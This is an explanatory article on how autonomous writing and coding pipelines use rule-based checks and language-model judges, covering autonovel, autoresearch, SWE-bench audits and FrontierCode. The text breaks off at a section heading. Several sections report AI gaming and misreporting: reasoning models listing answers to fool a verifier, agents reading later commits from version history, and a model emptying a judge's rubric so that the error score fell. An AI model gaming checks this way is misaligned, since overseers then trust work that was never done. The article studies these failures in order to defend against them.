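# Mechanical checks and language-model judges as feedback in autonomous generation pipelines

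## How an autonomous generation pipeline uses feedback

An autonomous generation pipeline is a program that produces a long text or a body of code by calling language models many times in sequence, with no person correcting the work in between. Such pipelines have written a full-length novel and built working music software for the web browser. Without a human reviewer, a pipeline needs feedback to determine whether a draft is good enough, what is wrong with it, and when more work has stopped helping. Some of this feedback comes from ordinary code that checks the draft against rules, and some comes from a language model that judges it.

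A pipeline divides its work into *stages*, each with its own product, such as an outline, then chapters, then a revised manuscript. The *generator* is the language model that writes or revises the draft. A *mechanical check* is a test that ordinary code runs and that always gives the same result for the same input. Examples include a scan for banned words; a parser, which checks whether a file follows the grammar of its programming language; and a unit test, which runs a small piece of a program and compares the output with the expected one. A *judge* is a language model that the pipeline calls separately from the generator to score or criticise a draft, usually against a *rubric*, the written criteria in its instructions. The judge may be the same model as the generator, with different instructions and no access to the generator's conversation.

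A *gate* is a point where the pipeline accepts a draft, sends it back or discards it. Many gates have a *pass mark*, the score a draft must reach to leave the stage. Accepting a bad draft is a *false pass*, and rejecting a good one is a *false rejection*. Both errors occur because the pipeline cannot measure quality directly and relies on a *proxy score*, a measurement that stands in for it. The generator's revisions can raise this score without improving the draft, or while making it worse. This is called *gaming*, whether or not the model intends it.

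### autonovel from premise to finished book

The autonovel pipeline wrote *The Second Son of the House of Bells* for the AI company Nous Research. The fantasy novel follows a fourteen-year-old in a place where the law is sung and every contract takes effect through sound. Hermes Agent, the company's general-purpose agent, created the pipeline's scripts. The most detailed account of the stages is the *autonovel* entry in spokes-wiki, a wiki on agent software. It lists about 27 scripts in four phases.

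The first phase, the foundation, turns a short premise into planning documents: a description of the invented world, a register of characters, an outline, a "voice fingerprint" that sets the prose style, and a canon, which lists facts that later chapters must not contradict. The pipeline scores these documents and revises them until the score exceeds 7.5, apparently on a ten-point scale. SourcePulse's *autonovel*, a summary of the project for software developers, describes voice, world, characters, outline and chapters as five layers, with changes passing between them in both directions. The plan can therefore still change if a later chapter requires a new fact about the world.

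In the second phase, the generator writes the chapters in order. The pipeline keeps each chapter that scores above 6.0 and retries the rest. Spokes-wiki describes this policy as "forward progress over perfection." A mediocre chapter can stand for now because revision comes later.

Revision begins with an automated cycle. A model edits the text adversarially, looking for what to cut, and the pipeline makes the cuts. A panel of simulated readers then assesses the result, a model writes a brief from their reactions, and the generator rewrites the text. The cycle repeats until the scores reach a *plateau*, a run of rounds in which the score no longer rises by a set amount. Claude Sonnet, a mid-sized model from Anthropic, drafts and revises the book. After the plateau, Claude Opus, a larger and stronger Anthropic model, reviews the entire manuscript, prompted to act as both a literary critic and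 a professor of fiction. Review and repair alternate until the major issues are gone. The last phase typesets the book and produces the cover art, an audiobook and a web page.

An independent port of the pipeline, tchr-dev's *autonovel*, uses the same two pass marks and the same two stopping rules, and its documentation describes the components in more detail. The adversarial edit finds 500 words to cut, and an ordinary script then matches the quoted passages against the text and removes them. The four members of the reader panel (an editor, a writer, a genre reader and a "first reader") are separate model calls, each with its own context, and they read a plot summary instead of the manuscript. The two Opus reviewers read the whole manuscript. The professor attaches a severity label to each complaint, and those labels determine when the review loop ends. The port also does not start drafting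 until a separate score for the invented world's lore exceeds 7.0, a condition absent from spokes-wiki's account of the original.

The pipeline uses two feedback signals throughout, which the project calls "immune systems". The first is a scan that uses regular expressions, or search patterns for text, to find banned words, clichés and breaches of "show, don't tell", the advice to convey a feeling through action instead of naming it. The second is a language-model judge that scores prose quality and fidelity to the chosen voice. The scan is repeatable and takes little compute, but it misses everything outside its list. The judge can notice a slack scene or an implausible motive that no pattern would match, though its verdict may differ on a second reading.

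The finished novel has 79,456 words in 19 chapters, which the pipeline merged from 24. According to spokes-wiki, it went through six automated revision cycles and six rounds of Opus review. SourcePulse gives the same word and chapter counts, but only spokes-wiki reports the numbers of cycles and rounds. These two counts measure effort and don't show how much any one round improved the book.

Dramatica's *A Pipeline Is Not a Storyform* (2026) reports that the project's files give different lengths for the book. Dramatica sells story-planning software and so has an interest in finding fault, but it cites specific figures. It found 19 chapters in the project's README (its introductory documentation) and in the file that records the pipeline's state, 23 chapters and 79,799 words in the plot summary, and 24 chapters and 72,422 words in the prompt for the reader panel. Merged chapters probably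 explain much of the difference. Even so, if the panel's prompt describes an older version of the book, the panel may be assessing a draft that no longer exists, and its scores are then of little use for judging the current one.

### The loop from autoresearch

Autovonel takes its basic procedure from autoresearch, a program Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026. In autoresearch, an AI agent tries to improve the code that trains a small language model. The agent changes the training script, trains the model for exactly five minutes and checks a single score. If the score has improved, the agent commits the change and builds on it. Otherwise, it restores the previous version and tries something else.

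The number is validation loss, here in bits per byte: how many bits the trained model needs, on average, to encode each byte of a text that it did not see in training. For a held-out text of *B* bytes, divided into tokens *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on (the word fragments that a language model reads),

bits per byte = −(1/*B*) Σ log₂ *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁ … *t*ᵢ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. Better predictions mean fewer bits. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the unit the same when the agent changes the model's vocabulary, so that, as Garry's List points out, even quite different designs compete on equal terms.

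Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, reported that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This test matters more than the number of successes because it was done outside the loop that selected the changes. Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older set of automatic tuning methods. He replied that those methods were far weaker because his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from its earlier experiments.

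The arrangement depends on the agent having no control over the measurement, since it could otherwise lower the loss by editing the code that computes it. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), which uses autoresearch as a test task, the instructions allow the agent to change only the training script. It may not change the evaluation function, the five-minute budget, the data or the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A run that crashes or ends without a readable loss counts as a failure, unless the cause is an obvious bug with a quick fix.

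*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the success of the pattern to a signal that is "scalar and unambiguous", since the loss either went down or did not. This is slightly overstated, because training involves chance and a small drop can be luck. But the loss measures something that a language model's designers want, on text the model has not seen, and is available within minutes. Karpathy claimed that agents could optimise any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate, or that has a proxy that is more efficient to evaluate.

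Fiction has no such metric, because there is no held-out text against which a program could compute how good a chapter is. The nearest equivalent is reader response, which *AutoFiction*, an open-source platform with 41 AI-generated books, collects through reviews, comments on chapters and paragraphs, and reading time. People have to read the books first, so an unattended pipeline cannot use this feedback between drafts. Autonovel instead uses its scan and its judge where autoresearch uses validation loss. A judge's score of 7.5 is one model's reading of a rubric that somebody wrote, so it does not have the same authority as validation loss, which is a property of the model and the test text.

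According to Dramatica's reading of the evaluation code, autonovel scores qualities such as the rigour of the magic system, the balance of foreshadowing, the placement of plot beats according to a popular screenwriting manual, and how a character's old wound leads to what the character wants. Dramatica argues that a book could do well on all of these and still make no coherent argument through its conflicts. The company proposes scoring against its own theory of story structure, but offers no evidence that this would produce better novels. Its narrower point, that a judge's score covers only what is in the rubric, does not depend on that theory.

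A test by the port's developer shows that a proxy score can differ from what people might take it to measure. The developer ran the first chapter of a sample novel, written entirely by AI, through two programs meant to detect AI writing. Both were wrong: one put the probability of AI authorship at 2.86%, and the other classified the chapter as entirely human. The developer credits the pattern scan, the style guides and the reader panel for the result, and adds that detector scores do not guarantee quality.

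Two other systems supply much of the practical evidence on feedback. *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026) describes an application-building harness that Anthropic published in March 2026. In this pipeline, a planner expands a short request into a specification, a generator writes the program, and a judge tries out the running result. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), published that September, describes a loop that rewrites the prompts of AI systems for contract review, compliance review and code assessment. The loop does not write long documents, which limits what carries over to a pipeline that writes novels. Wahi can re-run a set of test cases with known answers after every change to a prompt, but a novel has no known answers to test against.

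### Four jobs for feedback

A pipeline uses feedback to choose between drafts, decide whether a draft may pass a gate, tell the generator what to fix, and decide when to stop. The same number can be used for several of these purposes, but a signal that works well for one may be useless for another.

Choosing between drafts requires only their relative order, so a judge that scores every draft two points too high still picks the right one. Random error can change the order, and it also tends to inflate the winning score. Suppose the measured score is *s* = *q* + *e*, where *q* is the draft's quality and *e* is the measurement error. A loop that keeps the draft with the highest *s* favours drafts with high *e* as well as high *q*. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality on average, and the overstatement grows with the noise and the number of candidates.

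*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) compared reported and real gains in loops that rewrite a prompt and keep the new version if it scores better. The tasks were sorting questions by type (the TREC dataset) and sorting bank customers' queries by intent (Banking 77), and the loops began from an instruction that already worked well. When each version was scored on 16 items, the reported gains were 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking 77. On separate items not used for selection, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and stayed level on Banking 77. With 256 scoring items, the reported gains shrank to 5.4 and 3.3 points, and the real gains were 4.3 and 1.8. Each comparison used four runs, too few for the narrowing of the gap to reach statistical significance. The effect was clearer in loops that began from a one-sentence instruction. On Banking 77, the gap between reported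 and real accuracy in these loops fell from 15.7 to 3.4 points as the number of scoring items rose (p = 0.007).

An accuracy measured on 16 items has a standard error of up to 12.5 percentage points, compared with up to about 3 points on 256 items. A pipeline that asks a judge once for an overall chapter score has only that one score, so it can't reduce the error by averaging.

A gate compares a score with a fixed threshold, so the score's absolute level has to be meaningful. Autoresearch needs no such threshold because it compares each new version's loss with the old version's. Autonovel compares each drafted chapter's score with 6.0, so a judge that adds two points to every score is a serious problem, because chapters that deserve a 4.5 will pass. The port also ranks a book's chapters through a tournament of pairwise comparisons, with chess-style ratings, but even a perfect ranking wouldn't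 show whether the top chapter is good.

The right pass mark also depends on how much harm each error does. Autonovel sets a higher mark for planning documents than for chapters, which makes sense if a fault in the plan spreads to every chapter while a weak chapter can be revised later. Anthropic kept technical detail out of its planner's specification because it worried that an early mistake there would cause further mistakes in the code. Its harness also gives each criterion its own threshold, so an attractive design cannot compensate for a broken feature. Some gates need no judge, such as one that fails a training run when it crashes. Wahi's loop runs its mechanical checks before the judge sees a proposed change, and the judge cannot overturn a rejection. Interpreting a pass mark when the scores are noisy is a separate and large problem.

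A score alone is of little use to a generator repairing a draft, because a 5.8 doesn't show whether the dialogue is stiff or the chapter contradicts the canon. Autoresearch can work from a number because each attempt takes five minutes and the agent can tolerate hundreds of failures. Revising a novel by trial and error would take far longer; in the port, the Opus review is already the heaviest step of a run that takes several hours. Feedback is useful for repair when it identifies a fault and where it occurs. A pattern scan gives the exact position of each match, but it finds only the faults on its list. A judge has to describe the fault and its location in words, which can be vague or mistaken. In Anthropic's test with a browser-based music program, the judge reported, among other things, that the user could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button switched on without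 capturing sound. Both remarks were specific enough for the generator to act on without further investigation.

In Autonovel's adversarial edit, at least in the port, the judge quotes the passages it criticizes so that a script can find and delete them. The reader panel sees only a plot summary, so it can object to a slow middle or an unearned ending but not to a particular sentence. Wahi separates diagnosis from repair. One model explains why the test cases failed and may not propose any wording, and another drafts the change, because a single model doing both tends to invent an explanation that justifies the edit it was already going to make. None of this requires an accurate score. A judge may identify a real fault even if its scores are useless for choosing or gating, and well-calibrated scores don't guarantee good advice.

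To decide when to stop, a pipeline needs comparable scores from successive rounds and a limit on how many rounds without improvement it allows, called its *patience*. A pipeline with little patience may stop after two unlucky scores, while one with a great deal runs extra rounds that change the text without improving it. Flat scores may mean that the generator has reached its limit, or that the drafts are still getting better, or even worse, in ways that the judge's scores don't reflect. In Anthropic's design experiments, scores levelled off with room for improvement left, and their author regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

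Autonovel's second stopping rule ends the loop when the judge has no major complaints, so it relies on the judge's labels instead of its scores. A model told to criticise can nearly always find another fault, and a rule that required no complaints at all might never end the loop. The port therefore ignores complaints that the judge has labelled minor or has qualified. This makes the rule depend on consistent severity labels, because a judge that calls the same flaw major in one round and minor in the next will end the loop at random. Accounts of autoresearch differ on whether it stops. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a loop that continues indefinitely, while Kahn relays a commentator's description of instructions that include a stopping criterion. Wahi's loop allows three attempts to address a rejection, then abandons the iteration and restores the last prompt that worked.

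## Writing mechanical checks for prose and code

Mechanical checks differ in how much a pass establishes. A scan for banned words shows only that a draft doesn't contain those words, while a machine-checked proof can establish that a program never crashes on any input up to a certain size. Checks on code establish much more than checks on prose because another program can observe what code does when it runs, whereas prose has its effect only on a reader.

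### Checks on prose

The simplest check searches for banned words and phrases, as autonovel's scan does. The search pattern needs word boundaries, or a ban on "loom" will also catch "gloomy". Passing this check shows very little. A single hit also shows very little, because human writers use nearly all of these words too.

Rates are more informative. If a text of *n* words contains *h* hits, its rate per thousand words is

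*r* = 1000 × *h* / *n*

and a pipeline can compare this figure with the rate in human writing of the same kind. Sequences of two or three words usually make better entries than single words. "Voice trembling slightly" is a recognisable habit, while "voice", "trembling" and "slightly" are ordinary vocabulary.

A check can also measure how much sentence length varies, commonly with the coefficient of variation, *v* = σ/μ, where μ is the mean number of words per sentence and σ is the standard deviation. A chapter whose sentences are all about the same length scores close to zero. The acceptable range has to come from human-written chapters in the target genre, and even then the check is useful only at the extremes, because a writer may want an even rhythm for a page or two.

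Patterns for stated emotion match a form of "be" or "feel" followed by an emotion word, as in "was angry" or "felt afraid". They miss "anger filled her", and they flag dialogue where characters naturally talk about their feelings, so it helps to exempt text inside quotation marks.

A script can detect repetition by counting phrases that recur from chapter to chapter, or by computing the share of distinct words. That share falls as a text gets longer, because common words keep coming back, so a long chapter looks more repetitive than a short one. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), a set of tools for finding and removing phrases that language models overuse, deals with this by averaging the share over a moving window of 500 tokens. This average is one component of its measure of lexical diversity.

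The strongest check on fiction compares the text with a file of story facts, such as autonovel's canon. If the file gives a character brown eyes, a script can search for the character's name followed by a colour and "eyes", and report any colour other than brown. Unlike a word list, this check can find a definite error. However, most facts in a novel appear in too many wordings for a pattern to cover, and a sentence like "His eyes were grey" requires the script to work out whom "his" refers to. The file also has to be current, and it may not be, as the conflicting chapter counts in autonovel's own files show.

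### Deriving a list of overused phrases

A list that someone writes from memory reflects that person's irritations. Paech and colleagues instead derive theirs by comparing frequencies. For each model they generated 2,000 pieces of creative writing from prompts posted on Reddit, then computed for every word and phrase *p*

ρ(*p*) = *f*<sub>LLM</sub>(*p*) / *f*<sub>human</sub>(*p*)

where *f* is the frequency of *p* in the model's text or in human text. For single words the human frequencies came from wordfreq, a general database of word frequencies. For sequences of two and three words they came from Reddit stories and books in Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly older works. The procedure removes function words such as "a", "her" and "against" before it forms the sequences, so that "her heart hammered against her ribs" becomes "heart hammered ribs". A scanner that uses the list has to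 remove the same words from the draft, or it will find nothing.

For Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, the ratio was 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs", 731 for "voice trembling slightly" and 550 for "felt profound sense". The name "Elara" had a ratio of 85,513. The model evidently uses the name often, but the ratio is this large partly because the name is very rare in human text. When the human count is close to zero, one more occurrence in the human text can halve the ratio, and when the count is zero the ratio is undefined. A practical list therefore needs a minimum count in the model's output and a small constant added to the human frequency.

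The choice of human text also affects the result. "Stammered" scored 2,043, but the comparison was between stories and general writing. Novelists use "stammered" more than journalists do, so some of that ratio probably reflects the genre rather than the model. A pipeline that writes thrillers would do better to compare its drafts with published thrillers. A pipeline should also derive a new list when it changes generators, because Paech and colleagues found that overused phrases were similar within a model family but differed between families.

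Checking for sentence patterns requires regular expressions. The pattern "It's not X, it's Y" was up to 6.3 times as common in some models' output as in human writing. Paech and colleagues report its frequency per thousand characters. An English word takes up about six characters, counting the space, so one hit per thousand characters is about six per thousand words. Confusing the two units would make a limit about six times too strict or too loose.

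A high ratio shows that a model overuses a phrase, but some uses of that phrase may still be appropriate. Paech and colleagues advise people to review any list before using it, partly because an automatic list may penalise a legitimate dialect or minority style. Their example of a false alarm is "tapestry", a word that models overuse as a metaphor but that an essay on tapestry weaving can hardly avoid. Their software can relax a ban when the model has no good alternative, and it has a list of exempt words.

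### A passage scored by hand

The following passage, invented for this purpose, has 80 words.

> The lamp had gone out, and the weaving shed was completely dark. Mara felt a profound sense of dread. On the loom hung the tapestry, half finished, with its warp bitten through. Her heart hammered against her ribs. She was angry. "Who did this?" she asked, her voice trembling slightly. Tam's grey eyes did not leave the floor. "Mice," he said. "They came in from the barn when the first frost hit, and nobody thought to bring the cat over."

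The scan uses the three phrases from Gemma's list, the word "tapestry", and the pattern for stated emotion.

| Entry | Match in the passage | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| felt profound sense | "felt a profound sense" | correct hit |
| tapestry | "the tapestry" | false alarm: it is a real tapestry |
| heart hammered ribs | "heart hammered against her ribs" | correct hit |
| *be* or *feel* + emotion word | "was angry" | correct hit |
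| voice trembling slightly | "voice trembling slightly" | correct hit |

Five hits in 80 words give a rate of 62.5 per thousand. Excluding the false alarm leaves four hits and a rate of 50. Either rate would be worrying for a whole chapter, but in a passage this short each hit adds 12.5 to the rate. In a chapter of 4,000 words, each hit would add 0.25. Limits on the rate therefore make sense only for texts above a certain length.

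The passage has nine sentences, of 12, 7, 13, 6, 3, 9, 8, 3 and 19 words. Their mean length is 8.9 and their standard deviation is 4.8, so *v* is 0.54. A cruder script that ends a sentence at every question mark would split off "Who did this?", count ten sentences and get 0.62. Because *v* depends on the script, a limit taken from human chapters is valid only if the same script measures both the chapters and the text being checked.

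If the facts file lists Tam's eyes as brown, a lookup flags "Tam's grey eyes" as a contradiction. None of these checks finds the worst fault, which is that Mara sees the tapestry, the bitten warp and the colour of Tam's eyes in complete darkness.

### Checks on code

A parser catches only syntax errors. A type checker goes further and confirms, without running the program, that each operation receives the right kind of value, so that a function for adding tax to a price cannot receive a customer's name. A linter looks for suspicious or unconventional code, such as an unused variable. Its findings matter more for maintenance than for correctness. All of these tools are fast and report line numbers, so they are useful for repairing code as well as for gating it, but a program can pass all of them and still compute the wrong tax.

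The value of unit tests depends on who chose the cases. If the generator writes both the program and its tests, it can write tests that any program would pass. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple defence. FrontierCode is a benchmark from the coding company Cognition that grades whether a project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into its code, would accept an AI-written change. Its graders run the model's new tests on the unrepaired code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the repair cannot be evidence that the repair worked. Scope checks also limit the files that a change may touch and the number of lines it may add.

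End-to-end tests check whether the parts of a program work together. A script opens the application, clicks through a task as a user would, and inspects the result. In Anthropic's music program, where the record button captured no sound, a unit test of the button's state would have passed. A script that pressed the button, played a note and looked for audio in the saved track would have caught the fault, but someone would have had to think of testing for it.

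Machine-checked proof is the strongest check. A person or a model states a property in a formal language and writes a proof that the code has it, and a small, trusted program verifies every step. This used to take far too much work for ordinary software; verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, adds that the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. Such testing can try millions of inputs and still miss one that causes a crash, whereas a proof covers every input within its stated limits.

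A proof covers only the property stated. For example, Anthropic proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A library with this property could still return wrong answers, or fail when several threads use it at once. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and so benefits if this is true, but the argument is sound. They discuss an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to restate a software kit in the proof language Lean and obtained 16 sets of bug fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but the proofs covered a model of the code, which might differ from the code itself. The library proofs avoid some of this risk because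 they cover the compiled code that the machine runs. In an unattended pipeline, the choice of property also needs protection from the generator, which may choose one that is easy to prove but of little use if it writes its own specification.

### Measuring a check's errors

The pipeline's builder needs to know how often a check is wrong before letting it block drafts. To find out, the builder can run the check on drafts that people have labelled good or bad and count how often the check disagrees with the labels. The false-rejection rate is the share of good drafts that the check rejects, and the false-pass rate is the share of bad drafts that it accepts.

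Suppose a phrase scan with a limit of 8 hits per thousand words rejects 6 of 40 good chapters and 12 of 20 bad ones. Its false-rejection rate is 15% and its false-pass rate is 40%. The share of its rejections that are mistakes depends on how many drafts are good. If the generator produces 90 good chapters in every 100, the scan will reject about 13.5 good ones and 6 bad ones, so more than two-thirds of its rejections will be mistakes. The scan is therefore unsuitable as a veto for this generator, although it could still mark passages for revision. It would be much more useful with a generator that usually fails.

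Small samples can make a check look safer than it is. If a check rejects none of *n* good drafts, its true false-rejection rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For a check that correctly passes 30 good chapters out of 30, the rate could be as high as about 10%.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, made this kind of measurement on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. A model reads an issue and writes a patch, which is then run against unit tests the model has not seen. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review patches without telling them who or what had written each one. To look for false rejections, the maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. The tests had rejected valid work on one issue, or 3.7%. With only 27 issues, the 95% confidence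 interval runs from about 0.1% to 19%.

METR also gave the reviewers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the reviewers approved only about 68% of them. Human labels therefore contain errors too, and a builder who treats them as the truth will blame the check for some of the reviewers' inconsistency. METR adjusted for this by expressing every result as a percentage of the approval rate for human-written patches, so a model whose patches the reviewers approved 34% of the time would score 50%.

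Ordinary drafts may not expose a check's weaknesses, so Lu and colleagues also build difficult samples. Whoever writes a FrontierCode task plays a lazy or hostile programmer and tries to pass the checks with a wrong or incomplete solution. The task writer then writes a correct solution that differs from the reference and sees whether the checks reject it. An AI agent looks for further ways to cheat. Equivalent samples for a prose scan would be a dull chapter with no listed phrases and a good one with several.

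A log of rejections cannot replace these measurements. Wahi lists 13 rejections and reversals from about fifty rounds of prompt revision. Six followed a drop in the measured pass rate, and three were of prompts that told the model to read files or run commands. The log is good evidence that the checks caught real problems, but it does not show how many bad changes they let through.

### How checks reject correct work

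One of Wahi's checks was too rigid for its task. The system had to quote the offending words from a contract clause, and the check compared its quotation *A* with a human reviewer's selection *B* by token overlap:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The overlap is the number of tokens that the system's quotation and the reviewer's marked text have in common, divided by the number that appear in either. An answer passed at 0.50 or above. Suppose the reviewer marked 40 different tokens, of which 22 were a standard preamble, and the system quoted only the 18 that mattered. The overlap is 18/40, or 0.45, and the answer fails. Wahi found that correct answers failed this way when they left out boilerplate or shortened a long provision with an ellipsis. Dividing by the number of tokens in the system's quotation instead would accept these answers, but it would also give full marks to a single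 word from the right clause. The builder has to decide which error is worse, and can use labelled samples to measure how often each occurs.

Changes in output format cause cruder failures. In one of Wahi's runs, a prompt revision changed the requested output from a single JSON object (JSON is a standard format for structured data) to a list of findings. The model returned a valid list with correct classifications, but the scoring script was written for an object and crashed. Depending on how the surrounding program handled the crash, the run either stopped or recorded a pass rate of zero and discarded a sound change.

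In an early prototype, a model revising the instructions of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then produced text without any of the expected fields, and the script silently entered a 3 for each missing score. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the pipeline adopted the empty rubric. A check should therefore have three possible results: pass, fail and unable to tell. Wahi's later system applies each change provisionally and confirms that the prompt still parses and specifies the same output format before scoring begins.

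Rigid tests also affected SWE-bench Verified, even though expert programmers had screened its tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a working solution with any other function name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the problem description did not specify. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three faults.

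OpenAI's 59.4% is far higher than METR's 3.7% and the 5–10% error rate that Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* estimated earlier, largely because OpenAI audited problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have faulty tests. Its 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the full 500, which is within METR's wide interval. The same selection occurs in a pipeline. As the generator improves, it passes the fair tests, and faulty ones make up a growing share of the remaining failures. A test that competent drafts keep failing is therefore worth auditing.

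Some failures come from the environment rather than from the draft or the test's logic. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 problems because they do not run reliably on its machines. The usual causes are tests that need network access and conflicts between required software versions. A mechanical check gives the same result on the same input only if the environment also stays the same.

Less rigid tests can accept more valid solutions. For complex tasks, FrontierCode uses a language model to adapt the tests to the names and error messages in the submitted code, then runs them normally. This prevents failures like the one over `get_annotation`, but the result then depends partly on the model, which could loosen a test so much that a faulty program passes.

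### How drafts pass without doing the task

A check that is too loose lets bad work through, and models are good at finding such gaps. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model when a program confirms its answer. The task was to infer a general rule from examples. Given a train with a red car going east and one with a blue car going west, for instance, a model should answer that trains with red cars go east. Some models instead listed the answers, such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west." The verifier accepted the list because it checked only whether the output gave each train the right direction. In a subtler version, the model wrote what looked like a rule, but its conditions named the individual cars.

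Helff and colleagues exposed these answers by renaming the trains and cars while leaving their colours and other properties unchanged. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list of names no longer matches anything. They found shortcuts in GPT-5 models and in Olmo 3, an open model, but none in models without this kind of training. There were 458 shortcuts in the harder half of the tasks and 40 in the easier half. GPT-5 mini produced no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

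Other differences between the existing models could explain how they compare, so the training experiment is stronger evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, changing only the verifier. The copy trained with the original verifier produced more and more answers that passed it but failed the renaming test, while the copy whose verifier included the renaming produced almost none. These results come from one family of logic puzzles, but the method carries over to code. A pipeline can run a program on new inputs similar to those in its tests, and a program that has stored the expected answers will fail.

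Models can also find the answers in their working environment. Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* documents agents doing this on the benchmark, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. The original set-up returned each project to its state before the repair but left the full version history in place, so an agent could look up later changes. The Center's corrected version replaces that history with a single entry, restores the original only for grading, and cuts off network access. The equivalent in a pipeline is to keep tests, expected outputs and earlier evaluation results where the generator cannot read or edit them.

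Wrong code can often pass without any trick because the tests check too little. When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, low coverage was the label human reviewers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in an AI-assisted review. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken in some way, and withdraws the company's earlier recommendation of the benchmark. Low coverage is harder to notice than an over-strict test because a false pass produces no error message to investigate.

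### Passing tests and being fit to merge

A maintainer may still decline to merge a correct patch into the project's main code. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches and would not have merged roughly half of those that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency. Some rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue. The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to a review. METR expects better prompting to remove many of these problems, so the finding mainly shows how little passing the tests guarantees.

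FrontierCode tries to turn the maintainer's decision into explicit criteria. Some are blockers, which a change must meet to score at all, and others only add to or subtract from the score. One task asked for a single function to handle all warning messages in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output was identical, so no test of behaviour could catch the problem. The maintainer had made correct use of the function a blocker because, if someone later changed where it sends its messages, each long warning would be split between two places.

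Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard that October with larger tasks and 43% more blocking criteria. Several of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a parallel part has the same bug, a good programmer fixes both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at launch, at 45.5%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The scores are weighted, and a blocked change counts as zero, so they are not the percentage of changes a maintainer would merge. They show that current models often miss requirements a maintainer would take for granted.

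Ordinary code can check much of what separates a patch that passes its tests from one that can be merged, including limits on scope, the project's own lint rules and the requirement that new tests fail on the old program. FrontierCode uses a language model with written criteria to judge readability and sound design. It found no mechanical test for those qualities, even with more than 20 expert developers spending over 40 hours on each task.

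### What a scan can contribute to fiction

In fiction, nearly everything that matters is of this second sort. A scan cannot detect whether a death is moving or a motive believable, and a chapter can avoid every listed phrase and still be tedious. The Antislop experiments provide direct evidence of this. Paech and colleagues used two methods to retrain Gemma 3 12B to avoid a list of 8,000 patterns. The first reduced the listed patterns by 83% and the second by 81%, so the two models would score about the same on a phrase scan. But when GPT-5 graded their writing out of 100, the first model scored 67.5, almost exactly what Gemma had scored before retraining, and the second scored 54.6. GPT-5's grades are not human opinions, and Paech and colleagues call for people to repeat the assessment, but a 13-point gap is hard to explain as a difference in taste.

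Another mechanical check, lexical diversity, did detect the decline. The second model's diversity fell to 74% of the original level, compared with 95% for the first. A pipeline that scans for phrases should therefore also measure repetition, since a generator can avoid banned phrases by using a narrower vocabulary. It can also replace them with near-synonyms, such as "her heart pounded" for "her heart hammered". One precaution is to keep part of the phrase list out of the revision loop and use it only to measure the result. If the rate falls for the phrases that the generator has to remove but stays the same for the others, the revisions are removing the listed phrases without reducing the generator's use of similar ones.

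Scans are most useful in fiction for locating small faults, and a lookup can find a contradiction between chapters 3 and 17 when a judge sees only chapter 17. Paech and colleagues warn that telling a model to avoid a list of words has limited effect and may even prompt it to use them. When a scan finds a listed word, it is safer to send the generator the sentence containing it, ask for a new version, and let it keep the original where the word is right, as with Mara's tapestry.

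## Setting up a language-model judge and testing it against people

Anyone building a language-model judge has to decide what input it gets, what form its verdict takes, and whether it can run what it is judging. These choices strongly affect the verdicts, and only comparing the verdicts with human opinion shows whether the choices have improved them.

### A separate call or self-review

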